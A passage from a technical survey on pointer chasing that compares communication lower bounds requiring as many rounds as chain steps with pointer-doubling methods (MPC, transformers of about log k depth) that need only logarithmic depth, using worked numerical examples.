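Mao and colleagues removed both losses with a method they call gadgetless lifting. To lift a lower bound is to prove it for a restricted kind of protocol and then show that this kind can imitate all others. Earlier lifting theorems required the two parties' inputs to pass through many copies of a small two-party function, called a gadget, which pointer chasing lacks. Mao and colleagues' restricted protocols are those in which the useful information consists of the contents of individual entries, as when the parties share a random sample.

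They measure uncertainty by min-entropy, which is log(1/p) when the most likely value has probability p. Huang and colleagues had used it shortly before on related problems, because a min-entropy shortfall of ε bits changes probabilities by order ε rather than √ε. But min-entropy has no chain rule, so one can't simply add up the uncertainty of separate entries.

A procedure called a density-restoring partition replaces the chain rule. A message from Alice narrows the set of tables she could have. The procedure finds the largest group of her unfixed entries in which some combination of values is too probable, splits off the tables with that combination, and fixes those entries in the new piece. It repeats this on the remaining tables until none are left. In every piece, the unfixed entries are *dense*, meaning that no value of a single entry has probability above 1.08/n and a similar limit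 applies to every group of them. The analysis then picks a piece at random, with probability proportional to its size, and moves on to the next message. This keeps the overall distribution of tables uniform, unlike Viola's choice of the most common message.

At the end of each round, the analysis also splits the speaker's tables by the parity of the current pointer. After the split, the entry that holds the pointer has at most n/2 possible values, so it fails the density test and the partition fixes its value. The pointer is now known, but this raises the shortfall by at most one bit on average, compared with log n bits in the entropy proofs. Fixed entries drop out of both the set of tables and the collection it is compared with, so revealing a fully random entry doesn't increase the shortfall. Viola's accounting works the same way, which is why his bound doesn't subtract k log n either.

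What remains is a calculation about luck. Each bit of communication fixes at most 30 entries on average, so c bits fix at most 30c. A new pointer lands on a fixed entry of the other table with probability at most 1.08/n for each such entry. If this never happens in k − 1 rounds, the last pointer is still dense, and the protocol gives its parity correctly at most 54% of the time. Therefore

accuracy ≤ 0.54 + 1.08 × (k − 1) × 30c/n.

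Setting the accuracy to two thirds and solving for c gives the explicit bound in the previous section.

Nisan and Wigderson's random sharing relies on the same kind of luck, but the proof allows many more shared entries for the same amount of communication. When n is 2²⁰, random sharing uses 20 bits per entry, whereas the proof allows 30 entries per bit, a 600-fold difference. Some of that difference comes from constants chosen for convenience, but its dependence on log n comes from treating an entry as fully known once a single bit about it has been revealed.

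### What the proofs assume

All of these proofs give alternate steps of the chain to different parties. If Alice held two consecutive pointers, she could follow both without speaking, and the argument would not remove a round. In a scheme with many workers in two groups, the bounds therefore depend on how many times the chain crosses between the groups. A chain of k pointers scattered at random between the groups crosses about k/2 times, but one that stays within a single worker's share for long stretches may cross only a few times.

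Each party's table must also be hidden from the other party, though Viola's theorem still applies if they share some entries, because it allows some entries to be fixed at the start. Suppose both parties know the same n/8 entries of each table in advance, and the chain's starting entry is not one of them. The condition F + H ≤ n/4 − 2s then holds at the start for s up to n/16, so a protocol must still send more than 65,536 bits in the running example. If they know n/4 of the entries, the theorem gives no lower bound. For randomised protocols on long chains, a smaller overlap can save a round, as random sharing shows.

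The proofs also require tables with very little structure. Yehudayoff and Mao et al. both draw every entry independently and uniformly. Viola allows any sufficiently large set of tables, but the restrictions on a party's table may remove at most n/4 of its n log n bits of freedom, or 1.25% when n is 2²⁰. The bound fails completely for a table in which entry x always holds x + 7, because one short message describes it. Even requiring that no two entries point to the same place removes about 1.44n bits, so Viola's theorem as stated does not cover such tables, although they may still be hard for other reasons.

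The two tables must also be unrelated. Yehudayoff's independence argument fails if Alice can infer part of Bob's table from her own, and Viola's proof assumes that each of Alice's remaining tables can occur with each of Bob's. Workers who share background knowledge about the input may violate this requirement even if neither has seen the other's part.

The restriction to two parties matters less, because Huang and colleagues prove a bound for k players who each hold one level of a tree with t branches at every node. The players must follow a path from the root, and in each round they speak in order from the bottom level to the top. With k − 1 rounds, at least one round needs on the order of t/k bits. Using min-entropy improved this bound from t/k², the same gain as in the two-party problem.

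The assumption of separate inputs differs from the others because dropping it changes what a lower bound can count. In *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4*, one algorithm may read any entry of k tables, in batches, so nothing is hidden and the proof counts reads. The proof uses an adversary who fills in the tables as the algorithm reads them. The adversary makes each entry hold its own index, so reading a whole table reveals nothing about the chain. Writing zeros everywhere off the chain would not work, because an algorithm that read the whole last table and found only zeros would know the answer without knowing where the chain enters. When the algorithm reads the entry where the chain stands, the adversary redirects the chain to an entry that the algorithm has not yet read. With m entries per table and d rounds, the minimum is exactly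 (k − d)m + d reads. For 32 tables of 2²⁰ entries, this means 32 reads in 32 rounds and 1,048,607 reads in 31 rounds, and the algorithm can make the extra million reads at the same time.

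## The view that depth must match the length of the chain

When workers hold separate pieces of the input and send each other only short messages, there is a good argument that any number of workers will need as many rounds as the chain has steps. The argument treats the workers as two parties, Alice and Bob. It puts no limit on their computing power and lets them share coin flips, but it applies only when their messages are shorter than a threshold, which falls quickly as the chain gets longer.

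### Dividing the workers into two groups

Suppose w workers hold the two tables, and no worker has entries from both. Alice can simulate the workers who hold parts of her table and Bob can simulate the others, exchanging at most wb bits per round. If the workers can find and announce the last pointer in k − 1 rounds, Alice and Bob can do the same with at most (k − 1)wb bits.

One complication is that all the workers speak at the same time, while Alice and Bob take turns. Giving both of them a turn for every round would nearly double the number of turns, and with that many turns the problem is easy. They can avoid this by running slightly out of step:

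1. Bob sends what his workers would send in round 1.
2. Alice now knows everything her workers would have heard before round 2, so she sends their messages for rounds 1 and 2 together.
3. Bob sends his workers' messages for rounds 2 and 3, and so on.

This turns k − 1 simultaneous rounds into k turns with Bob speaking first, and it adds no bits. The bounds of Klauck and Yehudayoff cover exactly this case. For short chains they require order n/k bits in total, so the workers can save a round only if

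wb is at least of order n/k².

If only the worker who finds the last pointer has to know it, nobody needs to announce it, so following the chain takes k − 1 rounds. The bound then applies to schemes with k − 2 rounds.

For n = 10⁶ and k = 20, the threshold is 2,500 bits per round, ignoring constants. Ten workers who each send 100 bits per round send 1,000 bits in total, which is below the threshold, so they need all 20 rounds. A hundred workers who each send 1,000 bits per round send 100,000 bits in total, forty times the threshold, so the bound does not rule out a faster scheme.

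The parity list shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose the workers want only the parity of the last pointer, and everyone hears every message. In the team of a hundred, each of Bob's 50 workers holds 20,000 entries and can announce the parities of 18,000 of them, chosen at random, in the first 18 rounds. When one of Alice's workers finds the nineteenth pointer, she has a 90% chance of having already heard the parity she needs. In round 19 she announces that parity, or a guess if she hasn't heard it, and is right 95% of the time. In the team of ten, each of Bob's five workers holds 200,000 entries and can announce only 1,800 parities, so the same method is right about 50.5% of the time.

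The known theorems prove that the team of ten can't do better if its scheme must be deterministic and always right, but they don't prove this for randomised schemes that may make mistakes. In the deterministic case, Viola's bound of n/8 comes to 125,000 bits in total. Ten workers send at most 19,000 bits in 19 rounds, so they need a twentieth. For randomised schemes, the explicit bound from Mao and colleagues is about 11 bits per round, which is less than the 20 bits it takes to name one entry, so at this size it doesn't rule out any scheme worth considering.

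The randomised bound becomes useful for larger tables. With ten billion entries in each table, a team of ten that sends 100-bit messages for 19 rounds finds the right parity at most about 54% of the time on random tables, but with 20 rounds it can find it every time.

One can also state the threshold for a single worker. If each worker holds m of the 2n entries, there are 2n/m workers, and they stay below the threshold when

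b < m/(2k²).

The threshold no longer depends on the total size of the input. Doubling both the input and the number of workers does not help save a round, but giving each worker fewer entries does. On a chain of 20 steps, a worker in charge of 200,000 entries stays below the threshold with messages of up to 250 bits.

The chain's length matters more, because the threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the length. With a million entries per table and 100 steps, the threshold for the whole team is only 100 bits per round. Beyond about 220 steps, it falls below the 20 bits needed for a single pointer, and the argument no longer rules anything out.

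For longer chains, counting bits still gives a lower bound on the number of rounds. Fischer and colleagues showed that following the chain takes order k log(n/k) bits, regardless of the number of rounds, so workers who send wb bits per round need at least order k log(n/k)/(wb) rounds. For a chain of 10,000 steps and the team of ten, this is about 66 rounds, constants aside. The workers may well need far more, but this bound doesn't prove that they do. The case for matching depth to the chain is therefore strongest when the chain is short compared with the data.

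### Workers who reread the input and pass on notes

In the line of workers that Ought describes, each worker continues from the previous one's notes. Suppose each worker hands at most s bits of notes to the next, and the line goes through all of Alice's table, then all of Bob's, and then starts again. One trip through both tables is a reading.

Each reading can advance the chain by two steps, one in each table, so ten readings are enough for 20 steps. The notes must record the current entry and the number of steps completed, which takes about 25 bits.

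With nine readings, the notes pass between the tables 17 times. The final answer brings the total to 18 messages, which is too few for a chain of 20. Alice and Bob would therefore have to exchange on the order of n/k = 50,000 bits in total. Constants aside, leaving out one reading raises the length of each note from 25 bits to about 2,800. If the workers must never be wrong, Viola's bound gives about 7,000 bits per note, with no unknown constant.

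The limit on notes has to apply where one table ends and the other begins. A worker may remember any amount while reading their own part, but someone who could remember all of Alice's table while reading the other would need only one reading.

The order of the input matters too. If the line reaches Bob's table first, the workers find only one pointer in the first reading and need eleven readings. The effect is much larger when each step has its own table. If the 20 tables come in the order of the chain, the workers can follow the whole chain in a single reading with 25 bits of notes. If the tables come in the reverse order, the workers advance one step per reading. The bound by Huang and colleagues for players who speak from the bottom of a tree to the top covers this reversed order. A scheme may therefore avoid most of the depth by sorting its documents before anyone reads them, but only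 if each document can be matched to its step before the answers are known.

### Agents that each hold some of the facts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues consider language-model agents that each hold an equal share of N facts of the form f(x) = y. All the agents see a query that applies k functions one after another. A managing agent asks for one link at a time, as in the example of the friend of b's boss. Each link takes a fixed number of steps, so the depth is of order k, as is the amount of communication. The paper proves that the amount of communication is optimal and that the depth is optimal up to a factor of log(N + k).

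Adding agents doesn't shorten this task in the worst case, but the same paper finds that it shortens other tasks, such as tracking a state through a long list of changes.

The lower bound on depth comes from counting bits, not from the pointer-chasing bounds on rounds. In the hard case, two agents hold alternate members of a list of k permutations of five objects and must work out the combined effect of the whole list. Tesson and Thérien showed in 2002 that this requires exchanging order k bits. An agent sends one token per step, and a token carries order log(N + k) bits, so the exchange takes at least order k/log(N + k) steps. With a million facts, the logarithm is about 20, so the guaranteed depth, ignoring constants, is 50 steps for a chain of 1,000 and one step for a chain of 20.

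The proof also depends on messages being one token long. There are 120 permutations of five objects, so naming one takes seven bits. For a chain of 20, an agent that could send a 70-bit message could send all ten of its permutations at once, and the other agent could finish the task alone. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues deal with longer messages by counting a message of ten tokens as ten steps. This is reasonable when depth stands for elapsed time, because a language model writes its tokens one after another. But a bound on depth counted this way does not bound the number of rounds, which is how often the agents must wait for a reply.

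The pointer-chasing bound supplies that limit when the facts fill two large, arbitrary tables. Suppose one agent has half a million facts about who is whose boss, another has half a million about who is whose friend, and the query alternates between the two relations for 20 links. If each agent can send one 20-bit token per round, they exchange at most 760 bits in 19 rounds. By Viola's bound, agents that are always right would need more than 62,500 bits to answer in 19 rounds. The theorem on agents also assumes that they are always right. The two agents therefore need about 20 rounds, with no logarithmic factor, even if every message could hold 80 tokens. This conclusion is an inference from combining the two results, and neither paper states it.

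### When every worker can write to every other worker

The threshold counts everything a worker sends in a round, so it matters whether a worker broadcasts one message or sends a different one to each of the others. In *Clique Here*, Applebaum, Patt-Shamir and colleagues study a network in which each of n workers has a direct link to every other, and each link carries about log n bits per round. Each worker holds a table of n entries, and the chain runs through all n tables. The workers must find where the chain ends for every possible starting entry.

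With a thousand workers, each table takes about 10,000 bits, and each worker can send about 10,000 bits per round across all its links. Half the workers could send their entire input to the other half within a few rounds, although no single worker could receive all of it, so the cut argument can't show that more than a few rounds are needed. Applebaum and colleagues solve the problem in order log n/log log n rounds by improving on pointer doubling, which takes order log n.

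They had hoped to show that pointer chasing needs more than a constant number of rounds in this network, because it looks so sequential, but they did not find a proof. They did show that most yes-or-no functions of the workers' inputs need nearly n rounds, because there are far more such functions than there are faster protocols. This counting proof doesn't identify any particular hard function, and the paper leaves open the problem of finding one that needs more than a constant number of rounds. A natural description as a sequence of steps is thus weak evidence that a problem needs that many rounds, since the need must also come from limited communication.

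### When messages have to travel

Distance between workers has the opposite effect, because each handover from one table to the other then takes several rounds. *A tight unconditional lower bound on distributed random walk computation* (Nanongkai, Das Sarma and Pandurangan, 2018) uses pointer chasing to prove this for random walks on a network. A walk starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour. The task is to find where the walk ends when each link carries about log n bits per round, where n is now the number of nodes.

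Passing a token from node to node takes one round per step. A faster algorithm, already known, takes about √(ℓD) + D rounds for a walk of ℓ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the network's diameter (the largest distance between any two nodes). Nanongkai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better for a range of walk lengths.

Their proof builds a network with Alice's table at one end and Bob's at the other. Neighbouring nodes can have several parallel links between them, and the number of links grows so steeply along the path given by the two tables that the walk follows it with probability at least two thirds. An algorithm that finds the end of the walk therefore also finds the end of the pointer chain. Since the two ends are about D links apart, T rounds in the network give Alice and Bob only order T/D turns, so following each pointer takes order D rounds.

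The minimum depth here is the number of times information must cross the network multiplied by the time each crossing takes, not the number of steps in the walk. A walk of 100 steps in a network of diameter 4 takes on the order of 20 rounds, even though each step depends on the one before. The lower bound covers this case only for networks with more than about 200 billion nodes.

The same reasoning applies to a hierarchy of workers. Suppose the two tables sit three levels below the top worker, on opposite sides of the hierarchy. A message between them takes six rounds. Everything that crosses must pass through the top worker, so at most about 2b bits cross per round, instead of wb.

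Following 20 pointers requires 19 crossings, or 114 rounds. With 100-bit messages, only 22,800 bits can cross in 114 rounds, fewer than the 50,000 needed to avoid a crossing, constants aside. Adding workers at the bottom would not help. With 1,000-bit messages, 50,000 bits can cross in 25 rounds, so the argument cannot guarantee a depth greater than 25 rounds. In a hierarchy, short messages can therefore make the sequential depth several times the length of the chain.

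### When workers see almost everything

The two-party bounds require each table to be hidden from the other side, but in many schemes the workers' views overlap heavily. Viola and Wigderson (2009), in *One-way multiparty communication lower bound for pointer jumping with applications*, prove a bound for an extreme case of overlap. The pointers form a tree with k layers, and each of k parties sees every layer except its own, so party 1 can't see the first layer, party 2 can't see the second, and so on. Each party speaks once, and all the others hear it.

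The problem is easy if the parties speak in any order other than 1, 2, …, k, because some party then speaks before a lower-numbered one, for example party 5 before party 3. Party 5 sees the first four layers, so it can follow the chain through them and announce where it arrives. Party 3 sees the fifth layer and everything after it, so it can follow the chain from there to the end. This takes on the order of log n bits.

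When the parties speak in numerical order, the first doesn't know where the chain goes, and each later party lacks the pointer it needs to continue. Viola and Wigderson prove that the parties must then send at least n^(1/(k−1)) / k^O(k) bits, where n is the number of bits in each layer. The proof removes one party at a time. The first party's message can't depend on the first layer, so the others could reuse it for many choices of that layer's pointers and learn almost all the answers further down the tree, which is more than they could get from so short a message.

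For three parties and a million bits per layer, the bound is of order √n, or 1,000 bits. It weakens quickly as the number of parties grows. With 20 parties, n^(1/19) is about 2 even before the division, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the running example. The theorem is useful only when k is somewhat below √(log n), which here means about four.

The same paper extends the result to parties who speak repeatedly. With three parties, for example, some function requires only order log n bits if they speak 15 times in total, but a number of bits that grows as a power of n if they speak ten times. Parties who see nearly all of the input can therefore still need more rounds, though this guarantee is much weaker than the one for two separate tables.

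### An agent reading a tape

A single agent with access to all of the data may be limited by how it reaches the data. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of order kn for a language-model agent that only follows pointers along a tape, where k is the number of steps and n is the number of entries. For a random table in which no two entries point to the same place, the reading head moves at least 3kn/256 cells on average, provided that k is at most n/4. With a million entries and 20 steps, this lower bound is about 234,000 cells.

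This theorem depends heavily on the restriction on what the agent may read. For an agent that may also read ahead, and must always be right, the lower bound is only of order n, whatever the length of the chain. Zhao and colleagues also describe an agent with room for C entries in its context that needs order (n²/C) log C head movements on average. With C = 10,000 and ignoring constants, this agent needs fewer movements than one that follows the pointers only when the chain has more than about 1,300 steps. Reading ahead helps on long chains for much the same reason as sharing random entries does, since a long chain is more likely to use what the agent has collected.

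### Bounds for neural networks

Several recent papers prove limits on the neural networks behind such agents, based on how much information can pass through a network at each step. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model of a transformer. However its input is split into an earlier and a later part, the model can combine the two only through a short summary of the earlier part and a few individual tokens from it. If the size of the summary and the number of tokens are fixed, the model cannot do pointer chasing in a single step once the length of the chain grows with the input.

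The network can solve the problem once it writes down intermediate results, using one token for each pointer. This shows that k tokens are enough, but not that k are necessary. Tomlinson and colleagues do prove lower bounds for other tasks, such as deciding whether a list contains more ones than zeros, which takes a number of tokens at least proportional to the list's length. Pointer chasing can take far fewer tokens relative to the length of its input, since 1,000 tokens are enough to follow a chain of 1,000 steps through a million entries.

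Recurrent networks and state-space models are closer to the line of workers passing on notes, because they read their input in order and carry forward a state of limited size. The first section described how the two-party bound gives limits for multi-layer state-space models. Wang (2026), in *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?*, cites a related result from *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a recurrent network needs order k layers if its width is at most of order N/k⁶, where N is the input length. The sixth power makes this condition narrow. Ignoring constants, for a chain of 20 steps and a network of width 100, it holds only for inputs of more than about 6.4 billion tokens.

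Wang studies transformers that keep only part of their input in a cache, a common way to save memory. If each layer can consult at most s of the input tokens, a chain of k pointers requires about k/s layers, because each layer brings at most s more tokens within reach of the answer. With a cache of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 20 pointers, this bound shows only that at least one layer is needed. Wang conjectures a stronger bound, which multiplies k/s by the number of layers needed to carry a single pointer. Even if true, the conjecture would add nothing for a typical large model, because one layer can already carry a whole pointer. A layer with 32 attention heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry about 65,000 bits, while a pointer into a million entries takes 20 bits.

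Wang also proves a limit on this style of proof, which divides the chain into stretches and counts how many different results the network must distinguish at the end of each. A stretch always ends at one of n entries, so there are at most n results, and a layer that can carry log n bits can distinguish them all. For a network with such layers, no argument of this type can show that more than order k/s layers are needed. One possible way past this barrier is to adapt the two-party bounds for pointer chasing, which limit what the parties can learn before they know which entry matters. How to do that for these transformers without an unproven conjecture remains an open problem.

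## The view that logarithmic depth is enough

If the workers can together move as much data as the whole input in every round, they can use pointer doubling, which covers 1,024 steps in ten doublings, so they don't need a round for each step. However, they must also look up entries the chain will never reach.

Researchers on parallel algorithms have used doubling since the 1970s, and they now usually call it pointer jumping.

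### Doubling on the eight-entry tables

Each starting entry in the example from the first section gets its own worker. The worker for entry 1 knows that Alice's entry 1 holds a 3, so she asks for Bob's entry 3 and gets a 6. She now knows that two steps lead from 1 to 6. The other seven workers do the same for their entries, which gives the "two steps" row below.

| Starting entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
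|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| After two steps | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| After four steps | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| After eight steps | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

After that, the workers don't need the original tables. The worker for entry 1 asks the worker for entry 6 where two steps from 6 lead, and learns that four steps lead from 1 to 5. She then asks the worker for entry 5 where four steps lead, and learns that eight steps lead from 1 to 3. For other lengths, the workers combine rows they have kept. Six steps from 1, for example, are four steps to 5 and two more to 7.

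The workers made 24 lookups to follow eight steps. Only seven of those lookups contributed to the answer for entry 1, but nobody could have known in advance which seven.

### What each worker has to send

Suppose n = 10⁶, the chain has 1,024 steps, and there are 1,000 workers, each in charge of 1,000 starting entries. In each doubling, a worker sends 1,000 questions, using 20 bits in each to name an entry, and then answers about 1,000 questions from other workers at 20 bits each. Each worker sends about 20,000 bits per round, roughly a page of text.

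A question and its answer take one round each, so ten doublings take twenty rounds. If no two entries point to the same place, each worker can keep track of who will need her answers and send them without being asked, which brings the total close to ten rounds.

| Method | Rounds | Bits sent by a busy worker per round | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the chain | 1,024 | 20 | 20,480 |
| Pointer doubling | 20 | about 20,000 | about 400 million |

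Doubling uses about a fiftieth of the rounds but almost 20,000 times as much communication. Only 1,023 of its ten million lookups contribute to the answer.

This does not contradict the two-party bounds, because the team sends n log n bits per round, or 20 million, far above the threshold of about n/k² from the previous section. With that many bits, Alice could send Bob her whole table in one message. Doubling is useful when the workers together can handle this much data per round but each can receive only a small part of it. A worker who can receive only 20,000 bits per round would need 2,000 rounds to collect both tables, which is more than it would take to follow the chain.

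Workers with less capacity can spread each doubling over several rounds. Ten doublings require each worker to send 400,000 bits in total, which takes 400 rounds with a message cap of 1,000 bits and 4,000 rounds with a cap of 100 bits. Doubling takes as many rounds as following the chain when the cap is about 390 bits per worker, which lets the team send 2% of a table per round. Doubling can therefore take fewer rounds than following the chain with much less than full bandwidth, but it needs full bandwidth to reduce the number of rounds to order log k.

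Doubling saves less time on short chains. A chain of twenty steps takes about ten rounds by doubling, and this is faster than following the chain only if each worker can send about 9,000 bits per round.

### Massively parallel computation

The standard model for this kind of teamwork is massively parallel computation, or MPC. Karloff, Suri and Vassilvitskii introduced it in 2010 to describe systems such as Google's MapReduce, which process large datasets on many ordinary computers. Lingas (2026), in *On Solving Problems of Substantially Super-linear Complexity in Nᵒ⁽¹⁾ Rounds*, describes the usual version. An input of N words is divided among m machines, each with a memory of s words, where s is at least N/m. In each round, every machine can perform any computation on the data it holds, then send and receive at most s words in messages with any other machines. The aim is to use as few rounds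 as possible.

The machines' memories together hold the whole input, so all of it can move in a single round. A lower bound on communication therefore usually implies little about the number of rounds in this model. Roughgarden, Vassilvitskii and Wang (2018), in *Shuffles and Circuits (On Lower Bounds for Modern Parallel Computation)*, give the example of matrix multiplication, which requires communication proportional to the size of the matrix but which practitioners consider easy for MapReduce.

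Doubling fits the model well, but many entries may point to the same entry, and the machine that holds that entry would then receive more queries than it can accept. The machines can solve this by sorting the queries, so that copies of the same query end up together and need only one answer. When s is a fixed power of N, such as √N, sorting takes a constant number of rounds.

A round count in this model means little without the memory size. Lingas gives the example of a two-round method for choosing k centres for a set of points. If there are about √N machines with about √N words of memory each, delivering the method's messages to a single machine takes on the order of k rounds.

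### Telling one cycle from two

Researchers do not know whether any method can do substantially better than doubling, and they usually study the question through a simpler problem. The input graph is either one cycle of n nodes or two separate cycles of n/2 nodes each, and the machines must determine which.

If the links have a direction, doubling solves this in O(log n) rounds. Each node stores the smallest label seen so far, and at each doubling compares it with the one stored by the node it now points to. In a graph of a million nodes, after about 20 doublings, every node stores the smallest label on its own cycle. There is one cycle exactly when all the stored labels are the same.

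The one-versus-two-cycles conjecture holds that telling one cycle from two takes at least order log n rounds if each machine's memory is at most n^δ words for some fixed δ below 1, even with any polynomial number of machines. According to *Massively Parallel Minimum Spanning Tree in General Metric Spaces* (2024), the conjecture essentially implies that finding what lies t links away takes order log t rounds. If so, no method can beat doubling by more than a constant factor.

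The conjecture has become a standard assumption. In *Equivalence Classes and Conditional Hardness in Massively Parallel Computations*, Nanongkai and Scquizzato (2020) wrote that the only way so far to argue for lower bounds in this model had been to assume that some specific problem, usually this one, is hard. In *Simulations between Massively Parallel Computing and Distributed Computing*, Schneider and Werthmann (2025) describe an equivalent conjecture, that some problem a single computer can solve with logarithmic memory needs at least order log n rounds in this model. They compare disproving the conjecture to proving P = NP, because many problems that seem to need more rounds would become easy.

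The algorithm by Applebaum and his co-authors, described in the previous section, is slightly faster than doubling. It solves a different problem, in which each worker holds the complete table for one step, so it doesn't disprove the conjecture.

The view that logarithmic depth is enough doesn't depend on the conjecture either. Doubling works whether or not the conjecture is true, and if it is false, the workers may need even fewer rounds.

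### Why the conjecture is hard to prove

Without assumptions, researchers can prove only very small lower bounds. Roughgarden and colleagues study a model in which each machine receives at most s bits per round. A machine can also learn something from a message that fails to arrive, so the answer after r rounds may depend on more than sʳ input bits. The paper therefore represents the whole computation as a polynomial in the input bits and shows that its degree is at most sʳ. A function that requires degree n thus needs at least log n/log s rounds. With a million input bits and 1,000 bits per machine, that is two rounds.

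Unlimited machines can compute every function in that many rounds, rounded up. With a polynomial number of machines, a stronger lower bound might hold, but Roughgarden and colleagues show that proving one would settle the famous open question of whether NC¹ is smaller than P. NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits with a polynomial number of gates, two inputs per gate and a depth of order log n. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

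Their argument shows how to run such a circuit on the machines:

1. Assign one machine to each gate.
2. A gate's value depends on at most two wires one layer down, four wires two layers down, and so on. Ten layers down, it depends on at most 1,024.
3. A machine that can read 1,024 bits can therefore compute its gate from the values ten layers below, in a single round.
4. In general, each round covers log s layers, so a circuit of depth order log n takes order log n/log s rounds.

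When s is a fixed power of n, this is a constant number of rounds. If somebody proved that a problem in P needs a number of rounds that grows with n, however slowly, that problem could not be in NC¹, so P and NC¹ would be different. Telling one cycle from two is in P, so even a lower bound that grows far more slowly than log n would be a breakthrough. Lingas calls proving such bounds seemingly unfeasible.

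The simulation requires that every machine be able to read s bits in every round. If the total traffic is much less than that, the argument fails, so the barrier does not prevent proofs of bounds like those for two parties. The strong theorems about pointer chasing therefore apply when bandwidth is scarce, while for plentiful bandwidth there are fast algorithms and a conjecture about how fast they can be.

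### Transformers with about log k layers

In 2024, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky showed in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a transformer can use the same shortcut. A transformer runs its layers one after another, but within each layer it processes all input positions in parallel. Every position can copy information from selected positions at the same time, just as the workers all look something up at once in doubling.

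Their test task, k-hop induction heads, builds a chain of pointers out of ordinary text. Each position points to the letter right after the last earlier occurrence of its own letter. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is an a. The previous a is followed by a b, so one hop leads to that b. The last b before that one is followed by a c, so two hops lead to that c.

The paper proves that a transformer with ⌊log k⌋ + 2 layers can solve this task, with one attention head per layer and a constant width (the number of values stored per position). Two layers are enough for one hop, and each further layer doubles the number of hops, so 1,024 hops take 12 layers. The paper also proves a matching lower bound of order log k, assuming the one-versus-two-cycles conjecture. This bound applies when k grows as a power of the input length N, up to √N, and width times the number of heads stays somewhat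 below k. The proof simulates the transformer in the massively parallel computation (MPC) model with on the order of N² machines, so a transformer that was too shallow would give an MPC algorithm faster than the conjecture allows.

Conversely, a transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate any deterministic MPC method that uses R rounds. But the width it needs grows roughly as the fourth power of each machine's memory, so for an input of a million words this is useful only if each machine holds fewer than about 32 words. The construction for k hops does not need such a large width.

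The researchers also trained small transformers, with 500,000 to 5 million parameters, on strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Models with four layers handled up to about four hops, those with five layers about eight, and those with six layers about sixteen. The models' attention patterns matched intermediate steps of doubling, which is evidence that the models had learned the method.

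The same paper shows that this result depends heavily on the full bandwidth of attention. Some designs save computation by compressing what positions can exchange, or by letting most positions attend only to their neighbours. These designs need at least k layers unless they give up much of the saving. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate results must write at least k tokens unless it is very wide. The paper left open how deeper models that write out their reasoning compare.

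Later work extended the result to other tasks. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that repeating layers a logarithmic number of times lets a transformer decide whether a graph is connected and recognise regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can detect. A model of fixed depth d can therefore solve these problems for inputs up to a length that grows exponentially with d. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a logarithmic-depth construction for compositional questions. It also describes a 2024 proof about transformers in which each position sees only earlier ones, showing that those with L layers are strictly weaker at composing functions than those with L + 1.

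Wang adapts doubling to transformers that can consult only s tokens per layer. Working on one stretch of the chain at a time, such a transformer needs on the order of (k/s) log 2s layers if a layer can carry a whole pointer. For 1,024 steps and 64 tokens, this is about 112 layers, ignoring constants. The choice of tokens matters a great deal. Suppose each of ten doublings can use only a random half of the table's million entries, chosen without looking at their contents. By Wang's bound, the chance that all ten succeed is at most about 0.3%. Doubling is fragile when entries are missing because every stage needs a new lookup.

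### Chains that doubling can't shorten

Doubling requires a short enough description of where a stretch of the chain leads from every possible starting point. Sometimes this description is very short. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues consider agents that track a state through a list of changes, such as swaps in the order of five objects. The combined effect of any stretch, however long, is a rearrangement of the five objects, which takes seven bits to name. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold 1,000 of a million changes. Each agent works out the combined effect of its own changes, and the agents then merge their results in pairs, merge those results in pairs, and so on. The depth is of order N/w + log w for N changes and w agents, or about 1,010 steps here, instead of a million.

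For a table of a million pointers, it takes 20 million bits to describe where a stretch of steps leads from every entry. The workers can manage this only because they divide the description among themselves.

If the number of possible positions is much larger, the description is too long to write down. *On the Hardness of Massively Parallel Computation* (2020) constructs a chain of this kind from a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a random answer to each new query. The paper proves that a chain of T steps takes on the order of T/s rounds on machines with memory s, even with exponentially many machines, provided that no machine can hold more than a small fraction of the input. The proof shows that if machines could jump ahead in the chain too often, the random function and the input could be compressed into fewer bits than they need.

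In Schneider and Werthmann's version of this chain, each step passes the current state and the next block of the input to the oracle, and part of the answer becomes the next state. A machine can't usefully prepare for a state it hasn't seen, because there are too many possibilities and the oracle's answers show no pattern. For an input of a million words and machines that hold 1,000 words each, the chain has about 50,000 steps and takes on the order of 1,000 rounds, whereas 16 doublings would be enough if doubling worked.

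A random oracle is an extreme case because it has no structure. But the number of possible states is also a problem for workers who pass on notes. Even 100 bits of notes allow 2¹⁰⁰ states, far too many to prepare an answer for each. Doubling is possible only if the workers can describe what a stretch of work does without listing every set of notes it might start from.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that even transformers whose depth grows as a power of log n can't evaluate arbitrary circuits unless NC = P. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of such depth can solve, and most theorists believe it is smaller than P.

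### When a decomposition lacks the bandwidth

Total bandwidth depends on who can talk to whom as well as on how much each worker can send. Each of the 1,000 workers in the example needs only about a page of text per round, but every worker must be able to question any other, and the questions go to different people in every doubling.

In a hierarchy where workers talk only to those directly above and below them, much of this traffic has to pass through the top. If each side of the hierarchy holds half of the entries, about half of the questions and answers cross between sides, or 20 million bits per doubling. A top worker who can pass on 20,000 bits per round needs 1,000 rounds per doubling, so ten doublings take 10,000 rounds. Following the chain takes only about 6,100 rounds if the two original tables are on opposite sides and each crossing takes six rounds, as in the earlier example.

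## Question trees whose workers can read the whole input

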